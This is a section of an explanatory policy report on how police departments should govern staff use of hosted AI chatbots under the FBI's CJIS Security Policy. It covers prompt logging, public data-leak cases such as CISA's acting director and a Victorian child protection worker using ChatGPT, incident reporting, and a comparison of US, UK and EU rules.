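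Automated review is good at finding things with a fixed format, such as Social Security numbers, but may miss a disclosure in ordinary words, such as "his record came back clean". A language model would catch more of these, but it would have to process every prompt, so a hosted one needs the same contract and screened staff as the chatbot. Departments should also have someone spend a little over three hours a week reading about 100 unflagged prompts to find what the software misses.

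The FBI's rule doesn't set a sample size or require anyone to read the text. A quick weekly review of the audit records alone would probably satisfy it. A reviewer could sort the records by volume to find an officer who sent forty times the usual amount of data, and check for accounts that were active while their owners were on leave. A department with 25 officers, sending about 2,600 prompts a week, could start with this review.

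### A record that would have settled the Seattle case

For each prompt sent from a department computer, the investigators needed the following:

| Item | Question it would have answered | Do the FBI's rules require it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account, computer and time | Did the sergeant use AI at work, and how often? | Yes |
| Address of the service | Had the city approved the tool? | Yes |
| Model name and version | Which system suggested the wording? | No |
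| Text sent and returned, for 90 days | Did he enter sensitive information? | Not explicitly |
| Names of attached or retrieved files | Did anything go in besides the text he typed? | Yes for files he opened, unclear for files the AI retrieved |
| Number of the report | Which reports did he use AI for? | No |

The first two rows would have resolved the confusion over the scan. The fourth row, which the FBI's rules leave to the department, would have decided the case.

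The police probably couldn't have obtained this record from OpenAI because the sergeant hadn't gone through the city's IT department. They would have needed their own gateway. The FBI already requires agencies to monitor outgoing traffic continuously for signs such as the "unauthorized exporting of information", and to route most traffic to outside networks through servers that authenticate the user. Logs from those servers could have shown visits to ChatGPT even after someone deleted a computer's browsing history. Glenn's list of the evidence includes no network logs.

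Recording the text is harder because the gateway has to decrypt what staff send. This would also expose their messages to banks, doctors and unions unless the department exempted those sites. The FBI requires agencies to get a legal opinion on their monitoring.

Most departments would do better to approve one chat service, block the rest and get the text of conversations from the approved one. For example, OpenAI lets owners of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace export time-stamped conversations and uploaded files. The department then doesn't need to decrypt everyone's web traffic, and an officer with dyslexia has a tool he is allowed to use.

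## What breaches and compliance failures show

A department that logs prompts can see when an officer sends criminal justice information (CJI) to the wrong service. In several public cases, agencies learned of leaks by other means, often too late to determine exactly what data had been exposed. Sensitive government data has leaked in three main ways: staff sent it to public chatbots, contractors mishandled passwords and keys, and intruders broke into databases. Only the chatbot cases involve AI, but a hosted model also depends on contractors and stores text on servers that intruders can attack.

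Besides the Seattle sergeant's case, three chatbot cases have detailed public accounts. They involve a US cybersecurity agency, an Australian child protection service and an Australian flood-relief program. None of these is a police force, but similar cases could easily occur in one.

### An official with permission to use ChatGPT

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends federal civilian networks. In the summer of 2025 its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". Politico first reported the uploads in January 2026, citing four DHS officials, and TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) gives details.

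DHS blocked ChatGPT for most of its employees at the time. Three of the officials said Gottumukkala personally asked for an exception soon after he arrived in May. In August, security sensors detected the uploads and issued automatic warnings, several in the first week. Senior DHS officials began a review, and Gottumukkala went through the uploads with them. The review's conclusions haven't become public.

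CISA's spokesperson replied that he had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". She also said he last used it in mid-July, which seems inconsistent with warnings in August. The sensor records would show whether one side has the dates wrong or the warnings came weeks after the uploads. A delay that long would be worse for other agencies, because they could not act on a warning in time to stop further uploads.

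Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions on February 5, with answers due by February 19. He asked for a list of the documents, the findings of the review, and any guidance on what the exception allowed. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. About a week after the deadline, Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reported that Gottumukkala was moving to DHS headquarters. A senior DHS official told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that Gottumukkala had done "a remarkable job", so the move isn't evidence that the department disciplined him over ChatGPT.

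When someone exposes sensitive unclassified information, DHS policy calls for an investigation and a decision on discipline. The CJIS rules wouldn't have covered contracting documents. If the files had contained criminal justice information, Gottumukkala's permission wouldn't have made the uploads lawful, because an agency can't waive the Security Addendum that the company has to sign.

The sensors eventually detected the uploads because they passed through systems that DHS monitored, but the exception was the weak point. DHS already had its own chatbot, DHSChat, which keeps what staff type within federal networks. An agency that wants to let someone past the block should write down which kinds of documents the exception covers and when it ends. It should do the same for its most senior people, since junior staff are unlikely to refuse them.

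### A child protection report in Victoria

The most carefully investigated case is from the Australian state of Victoria. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, 2024) concerns a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents were charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. The court uses such reports to decide whether a child can live at home.

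The worker used ChatGPT to help write the report, and a team manager approved it. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the report's odd language and weak assessment of the risks. The report recorded that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, but later presented the same doll as a strength of the parents because they had provided "age-appropriate toys".

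The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one, and told the people affected. The mother, father and carer variously described feeling anxious and overwhelmed. The errors didn't change any decision about the child.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information, and claimed to have removed names and identifying details. Neither the department nor the commissioner's office could check this directly, because the department's logs showed visits to the ChatGPT website and nothing about what staff typed there. The office still found, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had entered names. It gave several reasons:

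- The passages that looked AI-written were full of names and other personal details.
- The worker used ChatGPT to save time, and removing every name and then putting it back would have taken time.
- Someone careful enough to do that would probably have noticed the passage about the doll.
- Colleagues described the worker entering clients' names while showing them how to use the tool.

This is a reasonable inference, and the third point is the strongest. The Seattle investigators had similar testimony and did not make the same finding, but they had only a sample report that the sergeant chose. The Victorian investigators had the document that caused the problem.

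A prompt log would have been better evidence than either inference. The worker's own ChatGPT account would have been too, since it shows past prompts unless the user has deleted them. The worker resigned, which limited what the department could ask.

The department then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year. It found 100 with signs that someone had used ChatGPT, including overly positive descriptions, unusual terms and American spelling. Reviewers sometimes disagreed because the unit's practice was generally weak, and they couldn't tell a chatbot's bad paragraph from a person's. One case in eight is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. None of the other cases affected the assessment of risk as seriously as the original one.

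The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner found serious breaches of two state privacy principles, which require reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from misuse and unauthorized disclosure. The department had argued that it already had suitable controls, including a policy on acceptable use of technology, online privacy and security courses, and three briefings for managers. The office replied that staff couldn't work out how to use a new kind of tool from general guidance.

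An American police department that relies only on the CJIS Security Policy is in much the same position, because the policy never mentions chatbots. If a regulator applied the Victorian reasoning, the department would need its own written rule, training on it, and some technical control.

Victoria's department wrote AI guidance in October 2023, but it mixed firm instructions with advice that staff do their own risk assessments. The office wasn't satisfied with this and ordered the department to ban child protection staff from using public AI text tools, to block fifteen of them, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grammarly, and to scan regularly for new ones. The department accepted the findings of a breach and agreed to comply. The requirement to keep the blocks in place ended on November 5, 2026.

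In the United States, most of this file, like most child protection records, would have fallen outside the CJIS rules. The exception would have been the parents' charges, if the worker had learned of them from an FBI index.

### A spreadsheet of flood victims

A breach in the neighboring state of New South Wales involved far more people but only one file. The NSW Reconstruction Authority runs a program that buys, rebuilds or raises homes in areas damaged by the 2022 floods. Between March 12 and 15, 2025, a temporary worker uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants' data to ChatGPT, which the authority hadn't approved.

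The spreadsheet of flood victims' data that a NSW government contractor uploaded to ChatGPT had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* gave an early estimate of up to 3,000 people affected, and noted that the NSW Reconstruction Authority disclosed the breach on a public holiday. According to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, forensic analysts later put the number at 2,031. The data included names, addresses, dates of birth, some health information and limited comments on people's finances, but no passport, driver's license, health insurance or tax numbers.

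The authority doesn't explain in its notice how the upload was discovered. According to the notice, the authority told the state's privacy commissioner, wrote to the people affected and offered them identity-protection support. An independent review recommended clearer policies and more frequent checks on data security. The authority has since put controls on uploading personal information to AI tools and limited data downloads from its main grants system.

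The download limit is the more useful control for police. An officer who pastes one report into a chatbot exposes a handful of people, but an analyst who exports a year of burglaries and asks a chatbot to find patterns could expose thousands in a minute. Few staff need to export records in bulk, and a department can restrict bulk exports without identifying every chatbot.

In an early notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the NSW Reconstruction Authority reported no evidence that the information had become public but couldn't rule it out. The later notice reports no evidence that the data is publicly available online or that "a third party" has accessed it. OpenAI is itself a third party, so the phrase can only mean one other than OpenAI. Breach notices commonly make this mistake, but the AI company is also a recipient of the data.

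### How many staff do it

Victoria's department also has one of the few hard numbers on chatbot use inside a sensitive agency. Its logs showed that nearly 900 of about 7,000 employees, almost 13%, visited the ChatGPT website from department devices between July and December 2023. In April 2024 the chief information officer emailed those employees to ask for examples of safe and constructive use. Ten replied, mentioning tasks such as translation, study and writing a small program for Outlook.

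The 13% figure is based on visits, so it includes people who only looked at the site. It leaves out anyone who used a phone or another chatbot, and it dates from ChatGPT's first full year, when far fewer people used such tools. It does not directly measure use by police, whose work and supervision are different.

There is less evidence about police officers' use of public tools. Coleman interviewed police chiefs and other executives in nine states for a national study, but wrote only that officers "may be quietly turning" to them. Executives are poorly placed to know about this, because officers have good reason not to tell them.

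Staff surveys have the same problem, as the response to the department's email illustrates. About 99% of recipients kept quiet, even though the department already knew they had visited the site and had asked only for good examples. Surveys that AI vendors fund deserve extra caution, because a high figure for unapproved use helps sell an approved product. A police chief who wants a number should start as Victoria did, by counting visits in the department's own network logs, which takes an afternoon and doesn't depend on staff reporting their use honestly.

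### A contractor's exposed keys

CISA had another failure in 2026, this time through a contractor. In a June 11 letter to the agency, Grassley (2026) summarized press reports from May about a contractor's employee who kept a public collection of files titled "Private-CISA" on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The files reportedly included passwords and cloud keys, some of them for highly sensitive AWS GovCloud accounts.

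At least two security research companies told CISA about the exposure. The collection went offline shortly afterwards, but the Amazon keys reportedly kept working for another 48 hours. CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data, but it wouldn't say whether it had seen evidence of a breach. Grassley asked how long the keys had been public and whether CISA had replaced them all.

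AWS GovCloud is also one of the main places where agencies can run Claude and OpenAI's models on CJI. Its FedRAMP High authorization, fingerprint checks and locked data centers do not stop a stranger who has a valid key, because Amazon's systems treat that person as the customer.

A hosted model adds more keys of this kind. Software that sends police reports to a model through an API identifies itself with a key, which a programmer can easily leave in the code. With some services, anyone who finds the key could list and download the files that the department's software had stored there. Taking the code off the internet doesn't cancel the key, as CISA's two days show. A department should know in advance who can cancel each key, including at the vendor, and how to reach them at night. It should also ask the vendor for keys that expire after a few hours. Such keys would have made the GitHub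 files mostly useless to anyone who found them late.

### Intrusions at the FBI

The FBI is investigating an apparent intrusion into the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), CNN reported on November 20, 2026. A person familiar with the matter confirmed it to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried as *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026). The FBI declined to comment. Sources placed the attack on November 19, according to *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026).

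Besides wanted people and stolen property, NCIC covers missing children, protection orders and suspected terrorists. Sabin (2026), in *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk*, cautions that a breach of NCIC doesn't necessarily mean that intruders took the whole database, or anything at all. The reports from the first few days left these questions open:

- who was responsible
- how they got in
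- which files they could read, and whether they copied any
- whether they could change records as well as read them

How the intruder got in matters most for local departments. Thousands of agencies connect to NCIC, so the intruder could have used a stolen login from one of them. In that case, the CJIS rules on multi-factor authentication and weekly log reviews were the defense that applied, and some agency probably failed to follow them. If the intruder exploited a flaw in the FBI's software, local departments could not have prevented the breach.

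An intruder who can change warrant records could affect safety on the street. An officer who stops a car and finds a warrant has to confirm it with the agency that entered it before acting on it. This check exists because records go out of date. It would also catch a false warrant planted by an intruder, but not the deletion of a real one.

In September the criminal group ShinyHunters attacked the FBI's recruitment site. The group replaced the site's images with a picture of a Pokémon and threatened to publish information on every agent and applicant unless the FBI took down a public warning about the group (Greig, 2026, *FBI investigating alleged ShinyHunters breach of its jobs site*). It gave news outlets samples of 5,000 agents' records. According to Sabin, it claimed to have taken two terabytes of data but never published it. Police have since arrested several people.

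The attackers announced this attack, so noticing it required no sensors. The headline of Kitson (2026), *FBI probes cyberattack tied to third party jobs portal*, links the attack to an outside company's system. The attackers stole personnel data, which the CJIS rules mostly don't cover, and former officials warned that criminals could use it to target agents, including those working undercover. An agency can therefore seriously harm its own people by losing data that its strictest rules don't cover. The same applies to a police department's applicant files.

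Greig counts the NCIC intrusion as the FBI's second cybersecurity incident of 2026. The Associated Press also mentions "suspicious activities" in March on an internal FBI system with sensitive information about surveillance and investigations, which would make the NCIC intrusion the third. In August, ransomware hit the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The affected system held information about the targets of investigations, which is much closer to what a police prompt contains than a list of job applicants is.

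Federal agencies have had weak controls for some time. Sabin cites a 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that 13 of 24 major agencies had reported significant deficiencies or worse in their information-system controls. The figure is self-reported and doesn't measure compliance with the CJIS policy. A police chief would learn much more from a count of how often local departments fail each part of a CJIS audit.

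These intrusions weaken a common argument against hosted models, that police data is safe as long as it stays in government systems, but they don't show that hosted models are safer. An intrusion into NCIC could expose millions of people at once. A careless prompt exposes only a few, but careless prompts are probably far more frequent.

### Which CJIS rules would have applied

Most of the data in these cases wasn't CJI. If it had been, the existing rules would already have forbidden most of what happened.

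| Case | CJIS rule that would have applied to CJI | What was missing in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CISA's acting director | Signed Security Addendum before a company receives CJI | Limits on the exception to the block |
| Victorian child protection worker | The same, plus limits on the use of criminal history | A clear rule, training and a block |
| NSW flood spreadsheet | The same, plus the rule that users get only the access they need | Limits on bulk downloads |
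| CISA contractor's keys | Protection of passwords, and agency control of encryption keys | Fast cancellation of exposed keys |
| FBI jobs site | Audits of outside providers, without penalties until October 2027 | Unknown |
| NCIC intrusion | Depends on how the intruder got in | Unknown |

A new ban in the CJIS policy would have added little in the chatbot cases, because the uploads were already prohibited or would have been. Naming chatbots in the policy would still help, because an officer would no longer have to work out that the words "private contractor" apply to an app on a phone, and a state auditor would have a specific question to ask.

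An audit every three years would not have caught any of the chatbot uploads in time to limit the damage. The Victorian lawyer needed about a week. Audits can only check whether the department has a block, a rule and someone reading the alerts.

### When CJI has gone to an unapproved model

Suppose an officer pastes the burglary report on Carl Voss, including the 2019 arrest from the FBI index, into a free ChatGPT account on a personal phone. The California Department of Justice bulletin on version 6.1 of the CJIS Security Policy says the policy uses "incident" for unauthorized actions or access involving criminal justice information (CJI). Pasting the report fits that description even if nobody at OpenAI reads it.

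Since version 6.1, the department can't wait to confirm an incident before reporting it. It has to tell:

1. its own staff responsible for handling incidents
2. the state's CJIS Systems Officer, the head of the state bureau that keeps criminal records, or the equivalent official for its type of agency
3. the FBI CJIS division's information security officer

The change is important for chatbots because confirmation is slow and sometimes impossible, as it was in Seattle. A credible complaint that an officer put CJI into ChatGPT should go to the state the day it arrives.

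The bulletin doesn't set a threshold for suspicion. A log entry showing that an officer visited ChatGPT shouldn't count by itself. If it did, a department of Victoria's size would have filed nearly 900 reports in six months. A colleague seeing a criminal history on the screen should be enough, as should an automatic alert for a Social Security number in text sent to an unapproved site. Departments should agree on examples like these with the state office beforehand.

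The notice should give the service, the time, the type of account and the kinds of record involved. It shouldn't include the text, because emailing Voss's criminal history to five people to report its disclosure could easily create another incident.

The officer may want to delete the conversation, but the department should ask him to wait until it has a copy. His account is probably the only place to see exactly what he sent. The copy may also be evidence in the case against Voss, since the defense may be entitled to know that a model rewrote the report. If the chat is on the officer's personal phone, the department may need his consent to copy it, so a supervisor should call the department's lawyer before touching the phone. The copy contains criminal history and needs the same protection as any other CJI.

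To limit further use of the data, the officer should immediately turn off the setting that allows training. The change may apply only to later conversations, so he should also delete the chat once the department has its copy and the lawyer agrees. He should check for shared links to the conversation, notes the chatbot has saved about him, and backups on his phone.

**Writing to the provider.** The department has no contract with OpenAI for this account, and the company may refuse to discuss a private customer's data with an employer. The request should therefore come from the officer, or with his signed permission. It should ask:

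- whether the company still holds the conversation, including in backups, fault logs and files for abuse review
- whether any employee or contractor has opened it
- whether the company has selected it for training, or already trained a model on it
- whether the service passed any of it to another company, for instance in a web search
- whether a court order prevents deletion, and until when

The company may answer only some of these requests. Grassley asked CISA in a letter whether it had tried to have its documents removed, which suggests that even a federal cybersecurity agency hadn't made this clear to Congress. The NSW Reconstruction Authority describes monitoring the internet for its data but doesn't mention any request to OpenAI. Asking takes one letter, and a refusal helps the state official who has to judge how serious the incident is.

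Version 6.1 also requires the people involved in an incident to repeat security training within 30 days. After any incident involving CJI, the department must also check its systems for missing security updates. That check makes sense after a hacker gets in but is useless after an officer pastes text into a website. The department should do it anyway, because the requirement has no exception and the check takes little work.

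The FBI's notification list includes only officials. The policy's incident rules, as the bulletin presents them, don't mention telling the people named in the report, such as Voss or Ana Ruiz, the frightened witness. State breach laws often depend on whether the data included identifiers such as Social Security numbers, so they may not require notice either. Both Australian agencies told the people affected, and the flood program did so even though no identity numbers had leaked. A department should do the same for anyone whose safety might depend on it. Ruiz can't do much about a copy on OpenAI's servers, but she might want to know about it in case the officer's phone goes missing.

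### What nobody can undo

Deleting a chat doesn't remove its text from a model that has already trained on it, or undo a reviewer's reading of it. The provider may also keep a copy after the deletion request, as OpenAI did when a court order suspended its deletions in 2025. The worker uploaded the flood spreadsheet to ChatGPT in mid-March, two months before that order. If the worker deleted that chat within about a month, OpenAI should have removed it before the order began. If the worker deleted it in the summer from an ordinary personal account, OpenAI probably still has at least the chatbot's side of the conversation. Gottumukkala made his uploads while the order was in force, so the same applies to them if he used an ordinary personal account.

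The type of information exposed also determines how much of the damage a victim can repair. A bank can replace a card number and a government can reissue a passport, but nobody can change a date of birth, a health condition or a past arrest. Police records consist largely of such facts, so credit monitoring, the usual offer after a breach, does little for the people in them.

The authority's monitoring would find the flood spreadsheet if someone posted it online, but it wouldn't show whether a model can reproduce a row from it. If a chatbot did give out an applicant's address, it would be in a stranger's private conversation, and the stranger couldn't tell a memorized address from an invented one. A lack of reports of such leaks is therefore weak evidence that they don't happen. The experiments on memorization are better evidence, and they suggest that the danger from a single upload is small.

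### Why public cases are a poor measure

A case becomes public only if somebody notices and discloses it, so agencies with better detection look worse. Suppose staff at a careful department send CJI to public chatbots 10 times a year, and the department catches half of the incidents. Staff at a careless department do it 60 times, and it catches one in twenty. The careful department reports five incidents and the careless one three.

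The CISA acting director's uploads to ChatGPT may have reached Politico partly because DHS had blocked the tool and had sensors that detected uploads. A small police department with neither control would have had no record of similar uploads to leak.

Which cases come to light also depends on how people notice misuse. The Victorian lawyer noticed bad writing, and a sensible report containing the same names would probably have gone through. Models write much better than they did in 2023, so this method will catch fewer cases even if staff use chatbots more. American spelling, one of the Victorian reviewers' clues, would not stand out in a US agency's report. Reporters found Microsoft's escorted engineers and Flock's overseas labelers, but they look where they expect a story, and they rarely expect one at a twelve-officer department.

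A fall in reported incidents after a ban is hard to interpret. Staff may have stopped using chatbots, or they may have moved to their own phones, where the department can't log their use. Comparing logged visits to chatbot sites before and after the ban doesn't help, because a block reduces them to zero either way.

State CJIS offices should receive a report of every suspected incident under version 6.1, so they could publish yearly totals by cause at little expense and without naming any department. The totals would still miss incidents that nobody noticed. Departments can learn about most pastes on a personal phone only if the officer admits to them, and officers will rarely do so if the usual result is discipline. A department could promise that anyone who reports their own mistake within a day will face nothing beyond the retraining the rules already require, unless the act was deliberate.

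## Choosing between the law enforcement rules and the alternatives

Most of the data in the public leaks fell outside the CJIS Security Policy, and the policy already forbade most of the uploads it would have covered. Agencies and legislatures still have to decide how much to rely on it. They could apply it to hosted models as it stands, add terms on AI, extend it to other offices that hold sensitive records, or use it alongside other sets of rules.

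### Applying the policy unchanged

A company that signs the Security Addendum already has to use criminal justice information (CJI) only for the agency's purposes, have its staff fingerprinted, and accept audits. No other US rules impose all three requirements on a firm that works for a ten-deputy sheriff's office. General wording also lasts longer than a rule about chatbots, which could look dated within two years.

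By default, the FBI applies its existing rules to language models, since the listed changes in version 6.1 include nothing on AI. Google sells on the same basis and lists language models among its CJIS products. Keeping the rules unchanged suits large companies like Google that have already been audited.

The main objection is that the general wording leaves too much open to interpretation. Two state auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a log without the text of prompts is good enough, or whether a provider can delete a prompt without destroying the disk. An officer has even less guidance. Victoria's information commissioner rejected a similar defense from the child protection department, whose staff had only general technology rules to apply to ChatGPT.

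State CJIS offices audit most local agencies, so they could remove most of the doubt with a two-page notice on prompts, logs and deletion. But they can only use a notice to interpret existing rules. The policy sets no maximum period for keeping abuse-monitoring logs, for example, so a state that wants a limit has to write one.

### Adding terms on AI

Minnesota has started writing its own terms by requiring vendor screening for products with an AI component. A fuller model comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. Its contract clause on language models took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describe the final version. Several of its terms would be useful in a police contract:

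- The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking.
- The company must report a material violation within 72 hours.
- The company must report within seven days any change that makes the model materially less accurate, more biased or less safe.
- Subcontractors that handle government data take on the duties too.
- The government can suspend use of the model at any time.

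The clause also covers AI built into document and productivity software, where many officers will first use it. The June draft exempted language models in common products such as word processors.

GSA added a definition of "government usage context" that police should copy. It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is working on. Suppose a small department's narcotics unit asks forty questions about wiretap applications in one week. The questions may contain no CJI, in which case the FBI's metadata clause would not apply, because it covers only metadata derived from CJI. But anyone who saw the pattern could guess that an operation was coming.

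A department that wants to test a new model on old reports needs to hear about a change before it happens, and the seven-day notice term doesn't clearly guarantee that.

The White House Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires federal agencies' contracts to bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public government data without the agency's express consent. JD Supra, which publishes law firms' analyses, reports that the ban covers both what an agency types in and what the model returns. The ban applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, according to the National Law Review.

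The phrase "publicly or commercially available" leaves a gap, because a company could argue that an abuse filter it uses only internally is neither, and train the filter on an agency's prompts. GSA's June draft was stricter. It prohibited using government data for model training or commercial purposes, according to PubKGroup, a publisher that covers federal contracting. It also let companies keep the data only when reasonably necessary and required them to certify at the end of the contract that they had deleted it, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations*. Will doesn't list either term among those GSA later changed, so both probably survived, but a state that borrows the clause should work from the final wording.

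Legislatures have tended to regulate police officers' use of AI, but not the companies that supply it. For example, the Virginia General Assembly's HB 249, *Law-enforcement agencies; use of generative artificial intelligence and machine learning systems* (2024), would have required the state's criminal justice department to write guidelines on AI in legal documents, evidence and surveillance, publish a model policy by January 2025, and set compulsory training. Every criminal justice agency would have had to adopt a matching policy by July 2025. The bill had no terms on what a vendor could keep, read or train on, and it died in committee in February 2024.

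Virginia's existing code, which the bill reprinted, may do more. It defines dissemination of records as any transfer of information, "whether orally, in writing, or by electronic means". Only staff of the agency that maintains the records are exempt. Under that definition, pasting a criminal history into a chatbot is plainly dissemination, whether or not a company that stores the text has "received" it.

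One argument against amending the FBI's policy is that it would be slow, because any change has to go through the Advisory Policy Board. Another is that the Board may lack technical expertise. *AI in Criminal Justice*, by a student team at Stanford Law School (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), lists the Board among federal advisory committees that could serve as models for governing AI. It reports that such committees are quick to set up and open to the public, but that their small staffs limit sustained technical work.

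GSA has shown that an agency can move faster. It took comments on a first draft in the spring, published a second in June and had a binding clause by October, using a "class deviation", which changes its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. The June draft assigned duties to four named roles, such as "LLM Developer" and "LLM System Operator", but the final version dropped them. Nvidia, which publishes its own models and so had an interest in the outcome, had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That argument is right for police too, because a rule about who holds the text will still make sense when the industry reorganizes.

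The FBI could also borrow existing technical rules. In August 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed overlays for AI, which are selections from its catalogue of security controls adapted to particular uses, such as a chat assistant or an agent. The CJIS policy already draws on that catalogue, so an overlay would fit into it easily. An overlay would help with matters such as access and logging, but it would help less with limiting what a company does with the prompts it lawfully holds, which is a matter for the contract.

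### Extending the rules to other sensitive records

Leaking a foster family's address can get someone killed, yet the CJIS policy protects that address less than it protects the plate number of a stolen pickup. The argument for extending the policy to such records is that harm depends on what a record reveals and has little to do with which database it came from. Much of the expensive work has also been done already. A cloud company that has screened fifty engineers for police customers could let the same engineers handle child protection files.

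Few organizations openly argue for applying the whole CJIS policy to all of their data. The nearest example is the Texas Juvenile Justice Department's ban on unapproved generative AI, which covers all of the department's data but requires much less than the full policy.

The strongest objection to applying the law enforcement rules to social service offices is that a national fingerprint search needs a federal law or an FBI-approved state law authorizing it, and many offices won't have one that covers a software company's engineers. The FBI's sanctions would also have little effect on a shelter, because the loss of access to federal databases that would seriously harm a police department doesn't matter to an organization that never had access. A shelter with four staff couldn't do weekly log reviews. Some families might stop talking to caseworkers if they learned that the state police audited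 the files.

An office can avoid much of this by copying the terms without joining the system. It can require the contract limits, encryption and immediate incident reports, buy from a service whose staff a state has already screened, and leave audits to the state's technology or privacy office. The office would give up the FBI's enforcement, so a company that breaks the terms would face only a contract claim. Most of these offices would still have much more protection than they do now.

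### Treating the policy as one layer

The remaining option is to use the CJIS policy for the FBI's data and other rules for everything else. Federal purchasing already works this way, with FedRAMP covering the cloud service's security and separate contract terms covering the model. The best argument for this option is that no single set of rules covers every problem.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Keeping the data | Training on the data |
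| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CJIS Security Policy | Agencies and contractors that handle CJI | No fixed limit for most CJI, tighter for criminal history | Purpose limits rule it out for criminal history and restricted files |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services that federal agencies use | General security controls | No rule specific to models |
| Memo M-25-22 | Federal agencies that buy AI | Left to the contract | Needs the agency's consent if the AI is public or commercial |
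| GSA clause | Companies that sell language models under GSA contracts | Only when reasonably necessary (June draft) | Banned (June draft) |
| California's SB 524 | California police and vendors of AI report tools | Police must keep first drafts | Only for the agency's purposes, with exceptions |
| State IT guidance | State employees | Left to each agency | Keep sensitive data out of public tools |
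| UK law on police data | Police forces and their contractors | No longer than the purpose requires | Only on the force's instructions |
| EU directive on police data | Police and other criminal justice authorities, and their contractors | Deadlines for erasure or review | Only on the authority's instructions |

The same rulebooks differ even more in how they control people:

| Rules | Screening of company staff | Logging | Enforcement |
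| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CJIS Security Policy | Fingerprint checks | Kept for a year, reviewed weekly | Audits, loss of access to FBI systems |
| FedRAMP | The company screens its own staff | Security events | Loss of authorization |
| Memo M-25-22 | Left to the contract | Left to the contract | Each federal agency |
| GSA clause | Access only as far as the work requires | Company documents its checks on subcontractors | Suspension, termination |
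| California's SB 524 | None | Who used AI, and which footage | Mostly challenges in court |
| State IT guidance | None | Left to each agency | Each state agency |
| UK law on police data | Police vetting staff set the level | Use of the data, plus advice to watch for company access | Data protection regulator, courts |
| EU directive on police data | Duty of confidentiality | Who consulted or disclosed data, when and why | Data protection regulators, courts |

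Only the CJIS policy combines staff screening with regular audits of local agencies, and the purchasing rules are the only ones that explicitly address training.

SB 524 limits vendors as well as police. A vendor may not share, sell or otherwise use what a police agency gives its AI, except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order. The law still lets the vendor access the data to fix faults, reduce bias, improve accuracy and refine its system, and a company could describe a lot of training as refinement. The limit does protect a witness's statement, which the Security Addendum may not.

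State IT guidance is the thinnest of the group. Handlogten found it in three states, New Jersey, New York and Washington. New York lets staff put non-public data into a public tool if leaders approve and clearly understand what the tool does with the data. A state caseworker would have to follow such guidance, but a city police officer wouldn't.

British law protects police data according to why the police hold it. The Police Digital Service's national *Using Cloud Services for Law Enforcement Data Guideline* (2026) defines law enforcement data as anything processed to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime, so a burglary victim's statement gets the same protection as the suspect's record. A force must also negotiate specific contract terms with the cloud company and, unlike an American sheriff, show that it needs the particular service and weigh the benefit against the risks to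 the people in the data.

Most of the large providers are American, which complicates the choice. Britain treats US companies on an approved list as safe for ordinary personal data but not for police data, even when both are on the same platform. Police forces have to write their own safeguards into the contract and assess the legal protections in the receiving country. The Police Digital Service wants them to ensure that a company forced to hand over data can't supply anything readable. Forces can do this for stored files by holding the encryption keys themselves. A hosted model has to process prompts in readable form, so the nearest equivalent for prompts is to make sure the company keeps nothing afterwards.

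The British assessment can also become a formality. The Police Digital Service tells forces that they "can construct an argument" that no alternative to the cloud offers the same benefits, though they must test that argument each time. It calls a reading of the law that would keep police out of the cloud "disproportionate, absurd and unworkable". It may be right, but a necessity test gives people little protection if forces know the answer in advance.

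One objection to layering is that a department with two IT staff can't combine eight rulebooks. A more serious one is that most of the rulebooks don't bind the department. M-25-22 covers federal agencies, and although state and local governments can buy technology through GSA's main catalogue of contracts, "the Government" in GSA's clause may not include a county sheriff. Unless someone turns these rules into local obligations, a department that says it relies on other frameworks may not be bound by any of them.

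A state office or purchasing cooperative could combine the Security Addendum, a training ban that covers every model, GSA's notice periods and a deletion date in one standard contract for local agencies to sign. OECD's summary of M-25-22 also lists protections against dependence on a single vendor, which a department should want before it accepts a free license.

### Whether strict rules push officers to their own phones

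People who oppose tight restrictions often argue that officers will use AI anyway, where nobody can see it. Shannon Belanger, a detective with the Broward Sheriff's Office in Florida, writes in Police1's *Why blanket AI bans create more risk than they prevent*, "Blanket bans do not eliminate use. They eliminate transparency." One example is a command staff that bans AI while polishing memos with Grammarly, which uses AI.

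Belanger's biography doesn't mention selling AI tools, though the detective has led AI projects. Belanger's evidence is two invented patrol scenarios. In one, an officer checks a report with an approved internal assistant. In the other, an officer working under an AI ban pastes a narrative into a public chatbot, which softens the description of the suspect. Both scenarios are believable, but they don't show how often such things happen.

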